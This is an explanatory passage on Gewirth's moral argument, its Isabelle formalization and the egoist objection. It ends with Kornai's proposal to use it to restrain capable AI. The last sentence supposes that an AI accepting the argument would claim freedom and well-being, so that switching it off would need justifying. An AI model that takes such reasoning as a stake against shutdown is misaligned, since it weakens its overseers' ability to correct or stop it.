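David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalized a version of the argument in Isabelle in 2018. Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows, once they had stated several premises that Gewirth leaves implicit. One of these is, roughly, that if an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.

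The argument needs that premise to get from line 2 to line 3, and critics had long attacked it. An egoist can say, "I need my freedom and I will fight for it, but I don't claim that you have any duty to leave me alone." The egoist accepts lines 1 and 2 and rejects the premise. The Isabelle formalization can't settle whether the egoist or Gewirth is right, but it shows precisely what they disagree about and rules out a failure elsewhere in the argument.

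In 2014 András Kornai, a mathematician and linguist, suggested that Gewirth's principle might restrain very capable AI systems, since any agent rational enough to follow the argument would have to accept it. This would work only if the system acted for purposes of its own, reasoned correctly about them, and then did what it concluded it ought to do. People often fail at the last step, and a proof in Isabelle gives no reason to expect a neural network to succeed. An AI system that did accept the argument would also have grounds to claim freedom and well-being, and its developers would then have to justify switching it off.
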